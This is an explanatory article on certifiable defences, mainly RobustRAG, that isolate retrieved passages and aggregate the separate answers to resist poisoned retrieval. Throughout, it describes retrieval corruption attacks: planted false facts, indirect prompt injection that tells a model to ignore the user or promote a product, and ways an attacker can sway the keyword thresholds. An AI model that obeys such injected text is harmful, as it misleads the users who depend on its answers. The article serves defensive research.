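# Isolate-and-aggregate defences in retrieval-augmented generation: what robustness costs in accuracy, latency and money

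## What attack do these defences answer, and what does isolating passages mean?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers a question using passages of text fetched for it. Without them, the model has only what it learned in training, which has gaps and goes out of date. Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and ChatGPT search all fetch text before answering. But anyone who writes some of the fetched text gains some influence over the answer. Isolate-and-aggregate defences limit that influence by running the model separately on small portions of the text and combining the separate answers, so a few bad portions can spoil only a few of those answers. These defences reduce accuracy, take longer and cost more money, and researchers have proposed several ways to lessen these drawbacks.

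In undefended RAG, a retriever (a search engine, or a program that compares numerical representations of texts) ranks the available passages by how well they match the question and returns the best k. The system joins an instruction, the question and all k passages into one prompt, and the model generates its answer from that. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) writes this as r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ), where r is the answer, i is the instruction, q is the question, p₁ to pₖ are the passages and ⊕ means joining texts end to end. The paper also introduces RobustRAG, the reference point for later defences.

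One of their example questions is "What is the name of the highest mountain?" Suppose k is ten. Six of the passages give Mount Everest as the answer, in various wordings. Three are about mountains but don't help answer the question. An attacker wrote the remaining one, which says the highest mountain is Mount Fuji. An undefended system puts all ten into the same prompt, and every word the model generates depends on the whole prompt, so nothing limits the attacker's passage to a tenth of the influence. That passage can even contain remarks that discredit the other nine.

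The one false passage in the Fuji example might not prevail against six. *PoisonedRAG*, which introduced the false-fact attack on RAG, relied on several planted texts per question, and *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states that such attacks work only when the false passages outnumber the retrieved passages with the correct answer. That rule is probably too strict, because in tests by Xiang and colleagues a single false passage among ten overturned many answers that the undefended system otherwise got right.

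An attacker can plant false facts in the texts a system retrieves, and *PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that a few such texts in a database of millions could usually produce a chosen answer to a chosen question. An attacker can also plant instructions addressed to the model, telling it to disregard the user's request or to recommend a certain product. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it works because the system's instruction and the retrieved passages reach the model as one stream of text. Unlike a false fact, an embedded instruction doesn't have to compete with the honest passages as evidence, and it can be unrelated to the user's question. Some defences cover only part of the problem. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, aims mainly at false content and leaves prompt injection aside. Isolation, by contrast, limits the attacker regardless of what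 the malicious passage contains.

### What the attacker controls

Xiang and colleagues call the attack retrieval corruption. The only limit on the attacker is the number of passages they control, k' of the k retrieved. They can give these passages any wording and any place in the ranking. Place may matter, because Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, suspect that one of the small models they tested gives extra weight to text near the end of the prompt. The attacker also knows the defence and its settings, the model's weights, the knowledge base and the user's question.

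This threat model is deliberately generous to the attacker, because defences that held against known attacks have often failed against new ones designed to beat them. A guarantee that covers every possible wording of k' passages avoids this problem, but it applies only to the generation step. RobustRAG assumes the attacker has already got k' passages into the results and does nothing to keep them out.

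Other papers assume a weaker attacker. In Tan and colleagues' model, the attacker knows the retriever but not the language model's parameters. Shen and colleagues consider an attacker who wants one specific output, such as a mention of their own product, whereas RobustRAG's attacker accepts any bad answer. The narrower aim helps the defender because a passage promoting a particular product tends to contradict the benign ones, and a filter can look for such contradictions.

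Attackers also differ in whether they inject passages or modify them. The list has a fixed length, so an injected passage pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage off the end. In the example, the Fuji passage displaces the tenth passage and leaves the best nine intact. An attacker who can modify passages may instead overwrite the clearest account of Everest at rank one. A proof of robustness must then allow for the loss of any one of the ten passages, whereas with injection it need only consider the loss of the tenth. Xiang and colleagues concentrate on injection and show in an appendix that modification requires no change to the defence, only a proof that covers more cases. The attacker in *ReliabilityRAG* replaces any k' of the k passages, which amounts to modification, although Shen and colleagues use the word "inject". The same k' can therefore describe different attackers in different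 papers.

### Why web search, and why so few malicious passages

Web search suits this threat model because anyone can publish a page, but few can get one into the top ten. Search companies have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate rankings through search engine optimisation (SEO). Xiang and colleagues infer that an attacker is unlikely to take over all the top results, and most of their evaluation uses one malicious passage in ten. Shen and colleagues require k' to be much smaller than k and add that the top ranks are the hardest to reach. Tan and colleagues consider poisoned databases more generally, where false text may enter through open platforms such as Wikipedia or through data vendors. They argue that planting enough passages to dominate the results would cost too much.

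That is plausible for the height of Everest and much less so for obscure subjects. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, says in an account reposted by SoylentNews that he spent 20 minutes on a blog post ranking himself first among tech reporters at eating hot dogs. Within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*. A Google spokesperson told the BBC that its ranking systems keep results "99% spam-free". Even if that is true on average, it doesn't help much when the only page on a subject is false. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a more systematic test, in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four English-web tools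 cited it within a week, while posts on other topics mostly had no effect. A natural explanation is that an invented concept has no accurate pages to compete with the false ones.

False passages can also multiply without an attacker. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) traces the story of a September 2025 Google "core update" that never happened. AI-written posts on SEO agencies' blogs described it, other sites copied them, and AI search tools then presented the update as fact. In such cases k' is not small, because a defence that counts passages treats one false page and four copies of it as five passages.

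### Isolating, then aggregating

An isolate-then-aggregate defence changes the middle step of RAG. It divides the k passages into non-overlapping groups of ω neighbouring passages and calls the model once per group, with the same instruction i and question q. Each call returns an isolated answer, rⱼ = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ gⱼ), where gⱼ is the text of group j. An aggregation rule then turns the isolated answers into one final answer.

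With ω = 1, the mountain question leads to ten calls. Six return Everest, and one returns Fuji. The three calls with unhelpful passages return "I don't know", which the aggregation leaves out as an abstention. The attacker's text was only in the prompt for the Fuji call, so no choice of words could have altered the other nine answers. An embedded instruction can likewise take over only the call that contains it. The defence must then count the remaining answers, which is harder because "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words.

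Since each passage belongs to only one group, k' malicious passages can spoil at most k' of the k/ω groups (rounded up). With ω = 2, the example has five groups, and the Fuji passage spoils one. With ω = 5, there are two groups, one spoiled and one clean. With ω = 10, there is only one group, which is the same as undefended RAG. Larger groups let the model see more evidence at a time but leave fewer clean answers to outweigh the bad ones.

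No way of grouping the passages can help if there is too little honest evidence. Xiang and colleagues sort the passages for a question into useful benign ones, noisy benign ones (harmless but no help) and malicious ones. Their feasibility condition is that the useful benign passages must outnumber the malicious ones. Otherwise, they argue, even a human could not answer reliably from the passages alone. Suppose three passages support Everest and three equally well-written ones support Fuji. A rule that correctly picks Everest from these passages would have to pick Fuji from the same passages if Fuji were the right answer and the attacker had written the ones for Everest. Writing quality can't distinguish the two cases, because the attacker can imitate any style.

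The condition holds in the mountain example, where useful passages outnumber malicious ones six to one. Five malicious passages out of ten always violate it, because at most five of the others can be useful. Germain's hot-dog ranking violates it with a single page. Even when the condition holds, the model must still draw the right answer from the useful passages, and the aggregation must recognise that those answers agree.

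Two assumptions behind the condition are open to dispute. The first is that the model's existing knowledge should be set aside, because nobody would need retrieval if that knowledge were reliable. This is fair for recent news but rather strict for well-known subjects such as Mount Everest. The second is that rank and date are not evidence of honesty, because attackers can manipulate both. Shen and colleagues disagree about rank. They argue that if the top places are the hardest to capture, a defence can reasonably trust them more, and their defence favours higher-ranked passages when it has to choose. Which position is right depends on how well the search engine resists manipulation for the question at hand, not on any property of the language model.

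### Earlier defences that divide and vote

The idea comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against attackers who tamper with training data. It divides the training set into parts, using a hash function, a fixed rule computed from each sample, to assign every sample to exactly one part. It then trains a separate classifier on each part and takes the class with the most votes. Adding or removing one sample changes only one part, and so at most one vote. A changed vote can take one from the leading class and give one to the runner-up, so the result holds if the attacker adds or removes no more samples than about half the leader's margin (the exact number depends on how the method breaks ties).

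The hash also prevents an attacker who adds a sample from moving the others between parts, because each sample's hash depends only on that sample. RobustRAG groups passages by rank and lacks this property when ω is above 1, because a passage inserted near the top shifts the ones below it into different groups. Its proofs must cover every position where the attacker might insert a passage.

Several other defences are related to Levine and Feizi's scheme. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes bagging, which trains on random subsets of the data and gives guarantees that hold with a certain probability. Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), reuses each sample in several overlapping parts to get stronger guarantees from the same data.

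A closer ancestor, *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), divides the input to defend against an attacker who can alter one small region of a picture, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. An image classifier computes many local features, each of which depends on an area of the picture called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a common network, that area measures 483 by 483 pixels, so a small patch falls within the receptive fields of most features and can corrupt a large share of them. PatchGuard uses networks with much smaller receptive fields, so that the patch touches only a few features, and replaces the usual averaging with a rule that detects and masks abnormally large values. Joining all passages into one prompt is equivalent to using a very large receptive field, and isolating them shrinks it. Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal worked on both PatchGuard and RobustRAG,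 which explains the resemblance.

PatchGuard's smaller receptive fields reduce accuracy somewhat on untampered pictures, and isolation has the same kind of drawback in RAG. A model that reads one passage at a time cannot compare it with the others, and cannot answer if no single passage contains the answer. Combining the isolated answers may also lose detail, a criticism Shen and colleagues make of RobustRAG. Isolation adds latency, the time the user waits, because the system makes several calls and then has to aggregate the answers, although the calls can run in parallel. It also costs more money, because each call repeats the instruction, the question and any worked examples in the prompt, and processing that text takes computation. Ten calls need not take ten times as long or cost ten times as much, since each reads much less text than the single long call they replace.

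## How are the separate answers combined, and what is guaranteed?

After the isolated calls, the system has up to ten short texts, one of which an attacker may have dictated. It has to find what the others agree on without letting the attacker's text interfere. RobustRAG has three aggregation rules for this. It counts votes for questions with listed options, and for open questions it either counts keywords or adds up probabilities while the model is writing. Xiang and colleagues first posted RobustRAG in May 2024 and presented an early form at a workshop of ICML 2024, a machine learning conference. They have since revised the paper, changing some settings and results.

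The arithmetic is easiest to follow with ω = 1, where each answer depends on a single passage. With larger groups, m', the number of groups containing a malicious passage, replaces k'.

### Majority voting

On a multiple-choice question, the model picks one of four lettered options for each passage, or a fifth, "No information found", which counts as an abstention. The option with the most votes wins, and differences in wording don't affect the count.

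Suppose nine benign passages give six votes for A, two for B and one for C. The attacker can add votes but cannot change these nine. Three malicious passages can raise B to five at most, still short of six. A fourth could produce a tie, and the result would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. In general, suppose the winner has a votes from benign passages and the runner-up has b. An attacker with k' malicious passages does best by giving all k' votes to the runner-up, so the winner is safe whenever a − b > k'. This holds whatever the malicious passages contain, because each passage yields at most one vote.

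A lead in the vote therefore does not guarantee a correct answer under attack. If the correct answer wins five of the nine votes and a wrong answer gets the other four, the system is right when nobody attacks it, but a single malicious passage can force a tie.

When k is fixed, a larger k' also leaves fewer benign votes. If one of ten retrieved passages is injected, nine benign votes remain. If three are injected, only seven remain, and the winner's lead among those seven has to exceed three.

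### Keyword aggregation

Open questions have no list of options, so the system needs another way to detect that "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" agree. Keyword aggregation does this by finding words that the answers share.

The system discards the abstentions and counts the remaining answers, n. It then runs spaCy, a library that labels parts of speech, on each answer. It keeps as keywords the nouns, names, numbers, adjectives, adverbs and symbols, reduced to their dictionary form ("frogs" becomes "frog"), as well as phrases made of several such words in a row. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" therefore share the keyword "Everest".

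Each keyword counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it. Without this rule an attacker could win by repetition. The system then keeps every keyword whose count reaches the threshold

μ = min(αn, β),

where α is a share of the non-abstaining answers and β is a cap on the number required. A final call gives the model the question and the surviving keywords, sorted, but none of the passages. The prompt describes the keywords as suggestions "provided by experts" and doesn't include their counts. Sorting matters for the proof, because the final answer then depends only on which keywords survive and not on an order that the attacker might influence.

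For short answers the defaults are α = 0.2 and β = 3. With n = 10, μ = αn = 2, so at least two answers must share a keyword. With n = 4, μ = 0.8, so one answer is enough. One is still enough at n = 5, where μ is exactly 1, but from n = 6 (μ = 1.2) a keyword needs at least two answers. The cap β only applies above n = 15, so it has no effect when the system retrieves ten passages.

When n is 5 or less, the filter removes nothing, so every keyword reaches the final prompt, including the attacker's. In the mountain example from the previous section, six benign passages answer, three abstain, and the attacker's passage brings n to seven. The threshold is 1.4, so "Fuji", with a count of one, is removed. If only three benign passages had answered, n would be four and "Fuji" would survive alongside "Everest". The final prompt would include both keywords but wouldn't show that "Everest" had three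 times the support. The model can use what it learned in training to choose between them for a famous mountain, but it can't do that for last week's news.

A higher α would filter out more lone keywords, but a lone keyword is sometimes the right answer. The first version of the paper gives one case where the filter works and one where it fails, both with five passages, α = 0.3 and β = 3. In the first, the question asks which species' females fake their own deaths to avoid males. The isolated answers are "European common frogs", "Some frogs", "Dragonflies" and, twice, "Female frogs". The keyword "frog" appears in four answers and "dragonfly" in one. The threshold is 1.5, so the filter removes "dragonfly" and the final answer is "Female frogs". At the current default of α = 0.2, the threshold would be 1 and "dragonfly" would have stayed in.

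The other question asks which organisation had recently suffered a cyberattack affecting its unclassified websites. Only one of the five passages is about NATO, the correct answer. One call abstains, and the other four each give a different organisation or group of organisations. With n = 4 the threshold is 1.2, so no keyword reaches it and the final call receives none. The model guessed NASA. Undefended RAG, which could compare the five passages, answered NATO. With α = 0.2, "NATO" would have survived, along with "SolarWinds" and "U.S. government". The filter cannot distinguish a lone correct passage from a lone malicious one, so any setting that keeps the first also keeps the second. When Xiang and colleagues raised the thresholds on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, certifiable accuracy improved but benign accuracy fell from 59% to 52%.

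Reducing answers to keywords also loses information at any threshold. The list of word types leaves out verbs, so "Brazil beat Argentina" and "Argentina beat Brazil" contribute the same individual keywords. "Sagarmatha" is the Nepali name for Everest, but it shares no keyword with "Mount Everest", so the two answers don't support each other. This loss matters little when the answer is a name, but more when it is longer. For biographies, the first version asked the model for lists of short phrases instead of prose and kept only phrases of more than two words, mainly because there were otherwise too many keywords for certification to be manageable.

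### Decoding aggregation

The alternative combines the outputs of the isolated calls while the answer is still being generated. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one. RobustRAG computes them separately for each group of passages, then adds up each token's probabilities across the groups.

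Groups without useful information drop out first: in the first version, those for which the model would reply "I don't know" with a probability of at least 0.99. For the rest, the system takes each step as follows:

1. It gives the model the question, one group of passages and the answer written so far, and records the probabilities for the next token. It does this once per group.
2. It adds up the probabilities for each token across groups. Let A be the largest total and B the second largest.
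3. If A − B > η, it appends the leading token to the answer. Otherwise it appends the token that the model predicts from the question and the answer so far, without any passages.

These steps repeat until the answer ends. In step 3, the system falls back to the no-retrieval token when the passages disagree too much to trust. With η = 0, the default for short answers, this happens only when the two leading tokens tie. With a larger η, the system uses the model's own knowledge more often.

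In the mountain question, suppose the answer so far is "Mount" and six benign groups each give "Everest" a probability of 0.9 and "Fuji" 0.02. The totals are 5.4 and 0.12. Even if the malicious passage makes the model give "Fuji" a probability of 1 in its group, the total for "Fuji" rises only to 1.12. Whatever the attacker writes, no token can get a probability above 1 from one group, so m' malicious groups can add at most m' to any token's total. They can also reduce one token's lead over another by at most m', because a group that gives "Fuji" a probability of 1 gives "Everest" 0. If the system summed the model's raw scores, which have no upper limit, one group could outweigh all the others.

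Isolation is less complete here than with keywords, because all groups continue the same partial answer. If a malicious token gets into that answer, the benign groups have to continue from it, and a model whose answer so far includes "Mount Fuji" will often finish the sentence to fit. A guarantee therefore has to hold at every token, which is easier for short answers than for biographies. The first version limited short answers to 20 tokens and biographies to 500.

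Decoding aggregation preserves word order and grammar, which keyword aggregation loses. But it needs the model's probabilities at every step, whereas keyword aggregation needs only the finished text. Xiang and colleagues tested decoding aggregation on open-weight models but not on GPT-3.5, where each token would have required a new set of calls.

### What τ-robustness means

The guarantee applies to one question at a time. Let P be the k passages retrieved without an attack, and let 𝒜(P, k') be the set of all passage lists that an attacker with k' passages could turn P into. Let M(r, a) be a score for the response r, given the reference answer a. The defence has τ-robustness on this question if

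M(r', a) ≥ τ

for every response r' that it could return on any list in 𝒜(P, k'). So τ is the worst score any attacker within the limit can bring about. For short questions the score is 1 if the response contains an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. In that case τ is also 1 or 0, and its average over a test set is the certifiable accuracy. For biographies, a language model grades factual accuracy, and τ can take intermediate values.

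Every defence has τ-robustness with τ = 0, since scores are never negative. Proving a higher τ is difficult because 𝒜(P, k') is infinite, and scores measured under known attacks can only overstate τ. RobustRAG's aggregation rules make a proof possible because infinitely many malicious passages can produce only a limited number of outcomes. The certification procedure uses the outputs from the benign passages alone to list every final answer that adding malicious passages could produce. It takes the lowest score among those answers as τ.

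For multiple choice this is the comparison of a − b with k'. The other two rules take more work.

#### Listing the possible keyword sets

Suppose j of the k' malicious passages yield an answer and the rest abstain. The attacker chooses j, so the procedure checks every value from 0 to k'. With n benign answers, the threshold becomes μ = min(α(n + j), β), and the keywords fall into three classes:

- Keywords with a benign count of at least μ always survive, because an attacker who injects passages cannot lower a count.
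- Keywords with a benign count below μ − j never survive, because each malicious answer adds at most one.
- Keywords in between survive if the attacker wants them to.

The procedure forms every possible combination of the in-between keywords, adds the ones that always survive, and makes the final call for each combination.

In the mountain example, suppose five of the six useful passages produce "Mount Everest" and one produces "Sagarmatha". If the malicious passage yields an answer, μ is 1.4. The Everest keywords have a count of five, so they always survive. "Sagarmatha" has a count of one, so it survives only if the attacker repeats it and raises the count to two. "Fuji" starts at zero and can reach only one, so it never survives. If the malicious passage abstains, μ is 1.2 and "Sagarmatha" drops out. The final call can therefore receive only two lists, the Everest keywords with or without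 "Sagarmatha". If the model gives a correct answer in both cases, τ = 1, and the guarantee holds for any text the attacker could write.

Checking each j separately matters because an attacker can do harm just by adding an answer. Suppose five benign passages produce answers and only one mentions the crucial name. The threshold μ is then 1, so the name is kept. Adding one malicious answer, on any subject, raises n to six and μ to 1.2, so the name is dropped.

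The number of combinations doubles with every in-between keyword. In the paper's first version, a question with more than 15 of them, which would have needed over 32,768 final calls, was counted as not certified. Enumeration cannot prove anything if μ is no larger than j, because the malicious answers can then push any word over the threshold without help from a benign one, and the possible lists are endless. With one malicious passage and α = 0.2, this happens whenever four or fewer benign passages yield an answer. The pseudocode in the first version takes the in-between keywords only from the benign answers and does not check for this case.

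#### Following the tree of tokens

For decoding aggregation, the certification procedure starts with an empty answer and works out which tokens could come next. It computes the totals from the benign groups alone, and the attacker can move the lead, A − B, by at most m' in either direction. If the lead exceeds η + m', the leading token wins whatever the attacker does. If the lead is at most η − m', the system always falls back on the no-retrieval token. In between, the attacker may be able to switch between those two tokens, so the procedure follows both branches. If η and the lead are both small, the attacker can get a token of their own choosing into the answer. The procedure can't bound the possible continuations after that, so certification fails with τ = 0.

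The table gives the ranges for one malicious group. The first version scaled its threshold by k, and its two settings for biographies correspond to η = 1 and η = 4 on the current scale.

| What can come next | Lead at η = 0 | Lead at η = 1 | Lead at η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading token only | above 1 | above 2 | above 5 |
| Leading token or no-retrieval token (branch) | none | above 0, up to 2 | above 3, up to 5 |
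| No-retrieval token only | none | 0 (a tie) | up to 3 |
| Possibly any token (certification fails) | 1 or less | none | none |

At η = 0 there are no branches. The answer is certain if the benign lead exceeds 1 at every token, and certification fails if the lead is 1 or less at any token. When η is at least m', certification never fails outright, but it may have to follow many branches. Ten two-way branches give 1,024 possible answers. For biographies, the first version sometimes produced more than a thousand possible answers, and grading them all with a language model cost too much. Xiang and colleagues instead graded a random sample of 100 and marked the results as approximations. These results are not guarantees, because the sample may miss the worst answer.

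A large η keeps the tree small but makes the guarantee less valuable, because more of the answer comes from the model's memory. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the model can answer the questions from memory. Without retrieval, the open-weight model Mistral-7B answered 30% of the Natural Questions sample (general questions with short answers) but only 8% of RealtimeQA. When several passages were malicious, a higher η sometimes improved certifiable accuracy on Natural Questions, but not on RealtimeQA.

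### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one question and the passages retrieved for it on one occasion. Certification requires the benign passages and the reference answer, so an operator cannot run it on a user's live question. A certifiable accuracy of 71% means 71% of the test questions passed. Questions similar to those in the test set may do about as well, but they have no guarantee. The first version used only 100 questions per dataset for most of its tests.

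A certificate for k' = 1 does not cover k' = 2. On multiple-choice questions, certifiable accuracy declines gradually as the number of malicious passages rises, and it stays above 50% with three out of ten. It must be zero with five out of ten, because the feasibility condition fails.

The guarantee covers whatever answer the benign passages agree on, even a wrong one. If six honest pages repeat the same mistake, the vote is very stable but wrong. Test-set statistics account for this, because an answer that does not match the reference scores zero, but a user has no reference answer to check against. In the case of the Google update that never happened, RobustRAG would keep the copied error and reject the one page that denied it, because it could not distinguish the correction from an attack.

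The guarantee also depends on the scoring rule, which counts a response as correct if it contains an accepted answer. If the accepted answer is Mount Everest, "Mount Fuji, not Mount Everest" would pass. The proof also assumes that the same prompt always produces the same output. Open-weight models can meet this condition by always taking the most probable token, but the GPT-3.5 interface did not offer deterministic output. The paper's figures for that model are averages over five runs, which makes them closer to careful estimates than to proofs.

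### When the attacker modifies passages

All the procedures so far assume that the attacker injects passages. An attacker who can modify existing passages is stronger. In a vote, they can overwrite a passage that supported the winner so that it supports the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The winner's lead must then exceed 2k' instead of k'. Suppose ten benign votes split seven to three and the attacker controls two passages. If they overwrite two of the winner's passages, the vote is tied at five. If they inject two passages instead, they get a tie only if the two lowest-ranked passages both voted for the winner.

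With larger groups, the proof must also cover every way the passages could regroup. If six passages are in groups of two and the attacker overwrites p₁, the malicious passage can take any of the six ranks, and the other five fill the remaining ranks in order. Discarding the group that contains the malicious passage leaves one of three sets of clean groups: p₃p₄ with p₅p₆, p₂p₃ with p₅p₆, or p₂p₃ with p₄p₅. The procedure repeats this for the loss of p₂, p₃ and so on, certifies each set, and keeps the lowest τ. For injection, it only has to consider the loss of p₆.

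Xiang and colleagues used Mistral-7B to compare the two attackers, with one malicious passage among ten. For keyword aggregation, they report α = 0.3 in this comparison instead of the usual 0.2.

| Dataset and aggregation rule | Certifiable accuracy, injection | Certifiable accuracy, modification |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, voting | 71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 38% | 28% |
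| RealtimeQA, decoding | 37% | 23% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 26% | 20% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 29% | 13% |

Modification hurts decoding most because, with η = 0, the benign lead must exceed 2 at each token instead of 1, and a single token with a smaller lead loses the certificate. As a result, on Natural Questions decoding goes from slightly ahead of the other method under injection to well behind it under modification.

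These percentages are lower bounds, and they depend on both the defence and the proof. The first version of the paper reported the same 71% for multiple choice under injection, but 67% under modification. For keywords under injection, with the same stated thresholds, it reported 45% on RealtimeQA and 47% on Natural Questions, where the current version reports 38% and 26%. A stricter treatment of questions with few benign answers would explain part of that drop, but so could a change in the test questions.

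## Why do questions that need several passages suffer?

In every example so far, at least one passage answers the question by itself, but some questions can only be answered by combining passages. Suppose a user asks in which town the first woman to climb Mount Everest was born. The search returns one passage that names the climber, Junko Tabei, and another, about the Japanese town of Miharu, that lists Tabei among the people born there but doesn't mention Everest. The answer requires both passages, and with ω = 1 each call to the model includes only one.

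Tang and Yang (2024), in *MultiHop-RAG*, call a question multi-hop if answering it means retrieving several pieces of evidence and reasoning over them. That definition covers several tasks, which isolation harms in different ways, so here "multi-hop" refers only to chains like the Tabei question, and "multi-evidence" to the whole class. Whether a question is multi-evidence depends on the retrieved passages as well as its wording. If the search had returned a biography of Tabei covering both her birth and the climb, one passage would have been enough. Similarly, one of Tang and Yang's examples asks whether Apple's 2019 or 2020 annual report discusses supply chain risk, and a single passage from the right report might answer it.

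### What isolation removes

When a question depends on a chain of facts, the model needs one fact to find the next. Isolation puts the passages containing those facts in separate prompts, so the model can't connect them. The prompt with the Miharu passage contains the right answer, but nothing in it shows that Tabei is the person the user is asking about.

Under isolation, a call gets only one side of a comparison. Tang and Yang give the example of whether Netflix or Google reported higher revenue for 2023. A call with only Netflix's figure can abstain or guess. If most calls guess the company in their own passage, the company with more passages wins the vote. With keyword aggregation, both companies and both figures may pass the filter, but the final prompt lists them in sorted order, usually with nothing to connect a figure to a company. Questions about the order of events compare dates,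 so they fail in the same way. Together, the two types make up 56% of the 2,556 questions in MultiHop-RAG. Many have yes-or-no answers, which keyword aggregation handles badly even when an isolated call gets them right. Part-of-speech taggers normally class "yes" as an interjection, and RobustRAG doesn't keep interjections as keywords.

When a count or list draws on several passages, isolation prevents any call from seeing them all. Five mountains higher than 8,000 metres lie at least partly in Pakistan. If each has its own passage, five calls return one mountain each, and every answer is correct but incomplete. With α = 0.2 and n = 5, the threshold is 1 and all five names survive. If a sixth call returns any answer, the threshold rises to 1.2 and the names drop out, except for the word "Gasherbrum", which two of the mountains share. If the question asks how many mountains there are, each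 of the five calls may answer "one", making the wrong answer unanimous. No call can add up the mountains, or notice that K2 and Mount Godwin-Austen are the same one. MultiHop-RAG has no category for counts or lists.

A synthesis question can be answered only by combining passages. Tang and Yang imagine a financial analyst who wants to know how Apple's sales have developed over three years. If each passage covers one year and each call reads one passage, no single call can describe the trend. The biographies in RobustRAG's tests come closest to this type, although one good passage can cover most of a person's life. Xiang and colleagues say that performance without an attack still needs to improve for long texts such as summaries.

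### One two-hop question, step by step

Suppose RobustRAG retrieves ten passages for the Tabei question. Passage A names her as the first woman to climb Everest, passage B gives Miharu as her birthplace, and the other eight describe the mountain. With ω = 1, a model that abstains whenever a passage doesn't answer the question will abstain on all ten, including A, which gives no birthplace, and B, which doesn't connect her to Everest. So n = 0 and the keyword list is empty. RobustRAG still makes the final call, and the model answers from memory, as it would without retrieval.

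Decoding aggregation has the same result. If the model would almost certainly abstain on all ten groups, no token has a lead, so at every step the system uses the token the model would predict without retrieval.

Suppose an attacker adds a passage claiming that the first woman to climb Everest was born in Sapporo. This single passage answers the whole question, so its call doesn't abstain. With n = 1 the threshold is 0.2, and "Sapporo" reaches the final call as the only town on the list. When the question was about the highest mountain, six honest answers outnumbered the false one. Here the honest evidence is still among the ten passages, but it is split between two of them, so no call produces an honest answer.

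Certification should therefore fail on this question. But the procedure published by Xiang and colleagues has no benign answers to draw keywords from here, so it scores only the answer from memory. If that answer happens to be Miharu, the procedure would report a guarantee that doesn't hold.

#### When partial answers help

Models don't always abstain when they should. Given passage A, the model might reply that Junko Tabei was the first woman to climb Everest, and given passage B, that Junko Tabei was born in Miharu. RobustRAG treats any reply that doesn't contain the words "I don't know" as an answer. With these two replies, n = 2 and μ = 0.4, so RobustRAG keeps every keyword. The final call receives the question, which asks for a town, and a keyword list that includes Junko Tabei, Everest and Miharu, so the model can still combine the two facts.

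This depends on small details. If the first reply adds "but I don't know where she was born", RobustRAG discards the whole reply, including Tabei's name. "Miharu" appears in only one answer, so it survives only if n is at most 5. If four of the passages about the mountain also produce answers, n rises to 6 and the threshold to 1.2, so "Miharu" drops off the list while "Junko Tabei", with a count of two, stays.

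When the attacker's passage is added to the two partial answers, n = 3 and μ = 0.6, so "Miharu" and "Sapporo" both reach the final call under the same conditions. The keyword list gives no reason to prefer either town.

Decoding aggregation can join facts in another way, because all groups continue the same partial answer. If the answer so far is "Junko Tabei was born in", the group with passage B can supply "Miharu" without access to passage A. This works only if the answer states the intermediate step, and a prompt for short answers tends to produce only the town. The system must also have kept passage B's group at the start, when it removed the groups likely to abstain.

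### Why a better voting rule would not solve it

Different thresholds or a reworded prompt would change the details of this example, but there is a deeper obstacle. The following argument extends Xiang and colleagues' feasibility condition but is not a published result.

Suppose larger groups put passages A and B in the same call. One group now answers "Miharu" and the others abstain. The aggregation rule can return that answer only if it accepts answers supported by a single group. But one malicious passage can also give "Sapporo" the support of one group. A rule that treats all groups alike then has one vote for each town and, as with equal support for Everest and Fuji, no basis for choosing between them. Requiring support from two groups would exclude the true answer along with the false one.

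Reading all the passages together can't provide a guarantee either, even though passages A and B support each other. The table shows why in two possible situations, each with the same three passages and one attacker.

| Passage | If Tabei was born in Miharu | If Tabei was born in Sapporo |
|---|---|---|
| A: Tabei was the first woman to climb Everest | Honest | Honest |
| B: Tabei was born in Miharu | Honest | Malicious |
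| C: The first woman to climb Everest was born in Sapporo | Malicious | Honest |

The text is identical in both situations, so a method that relies on the text alone must treat them the same way and will be wrong in at least one. Both situations satisfy the feasibility condition, because two useful honest passages outnumber one malicious passage. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient when the evidence comes in parts. A stricter version would require every fact the answer depends on to have more honest passages supporting it than the attacker controls. For example, nine passages that name Tabei would not protect the answer if only one gave her birthplace.

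This argument is about guarantees. Average performance can be much better, because many attackers won't write the most damaging passage possible, and when nobody attacks, a model that reads A and B together can usually answer the question.

#### What can break the tie

Repeated evidence is the simplest remedy. Suppose three passages name Tabei, three others give Miharu as her birthplace, and all six produce partial answers. With the attacker's passage, n = 7 and μ = 1.4, so "Miharu" survives with a count of three and "Sapporo" drops out with a count of one. But the web probably repeats the famous fact in a chain much more often than the obscure one.

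A defence could also use a trusted ranking, as Shen and colleagues' does, to choose between the two towns. But for chains, this could favour the attacker, because the Miharu passage shares few words with a question about Everest and may rank low, whereas an attacker can write a passage that closely matches the question. Tang and Yang also warn that ordinary similarity matching may work poorly for questions that draw on several sources.

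The model's own knowledge can help. A model that already knows Tabei was the first woman to climb Everest can answer from passage B alone. A model that knows she was Japanese may also reject a passage that has her born in Paris, but that doesn't help it choose between Miharu and Sapporo, which are both in Japan, and an attacker can pick a plausible lie. Xiang and colleagues tested only single-hop tasks, so their accuracy figures and certificates are little guide to performance on multi-hop questions. They left those to future work, suggesting that a system might split them into simpler ones.

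### Multi-hop questions are harder even without isolation

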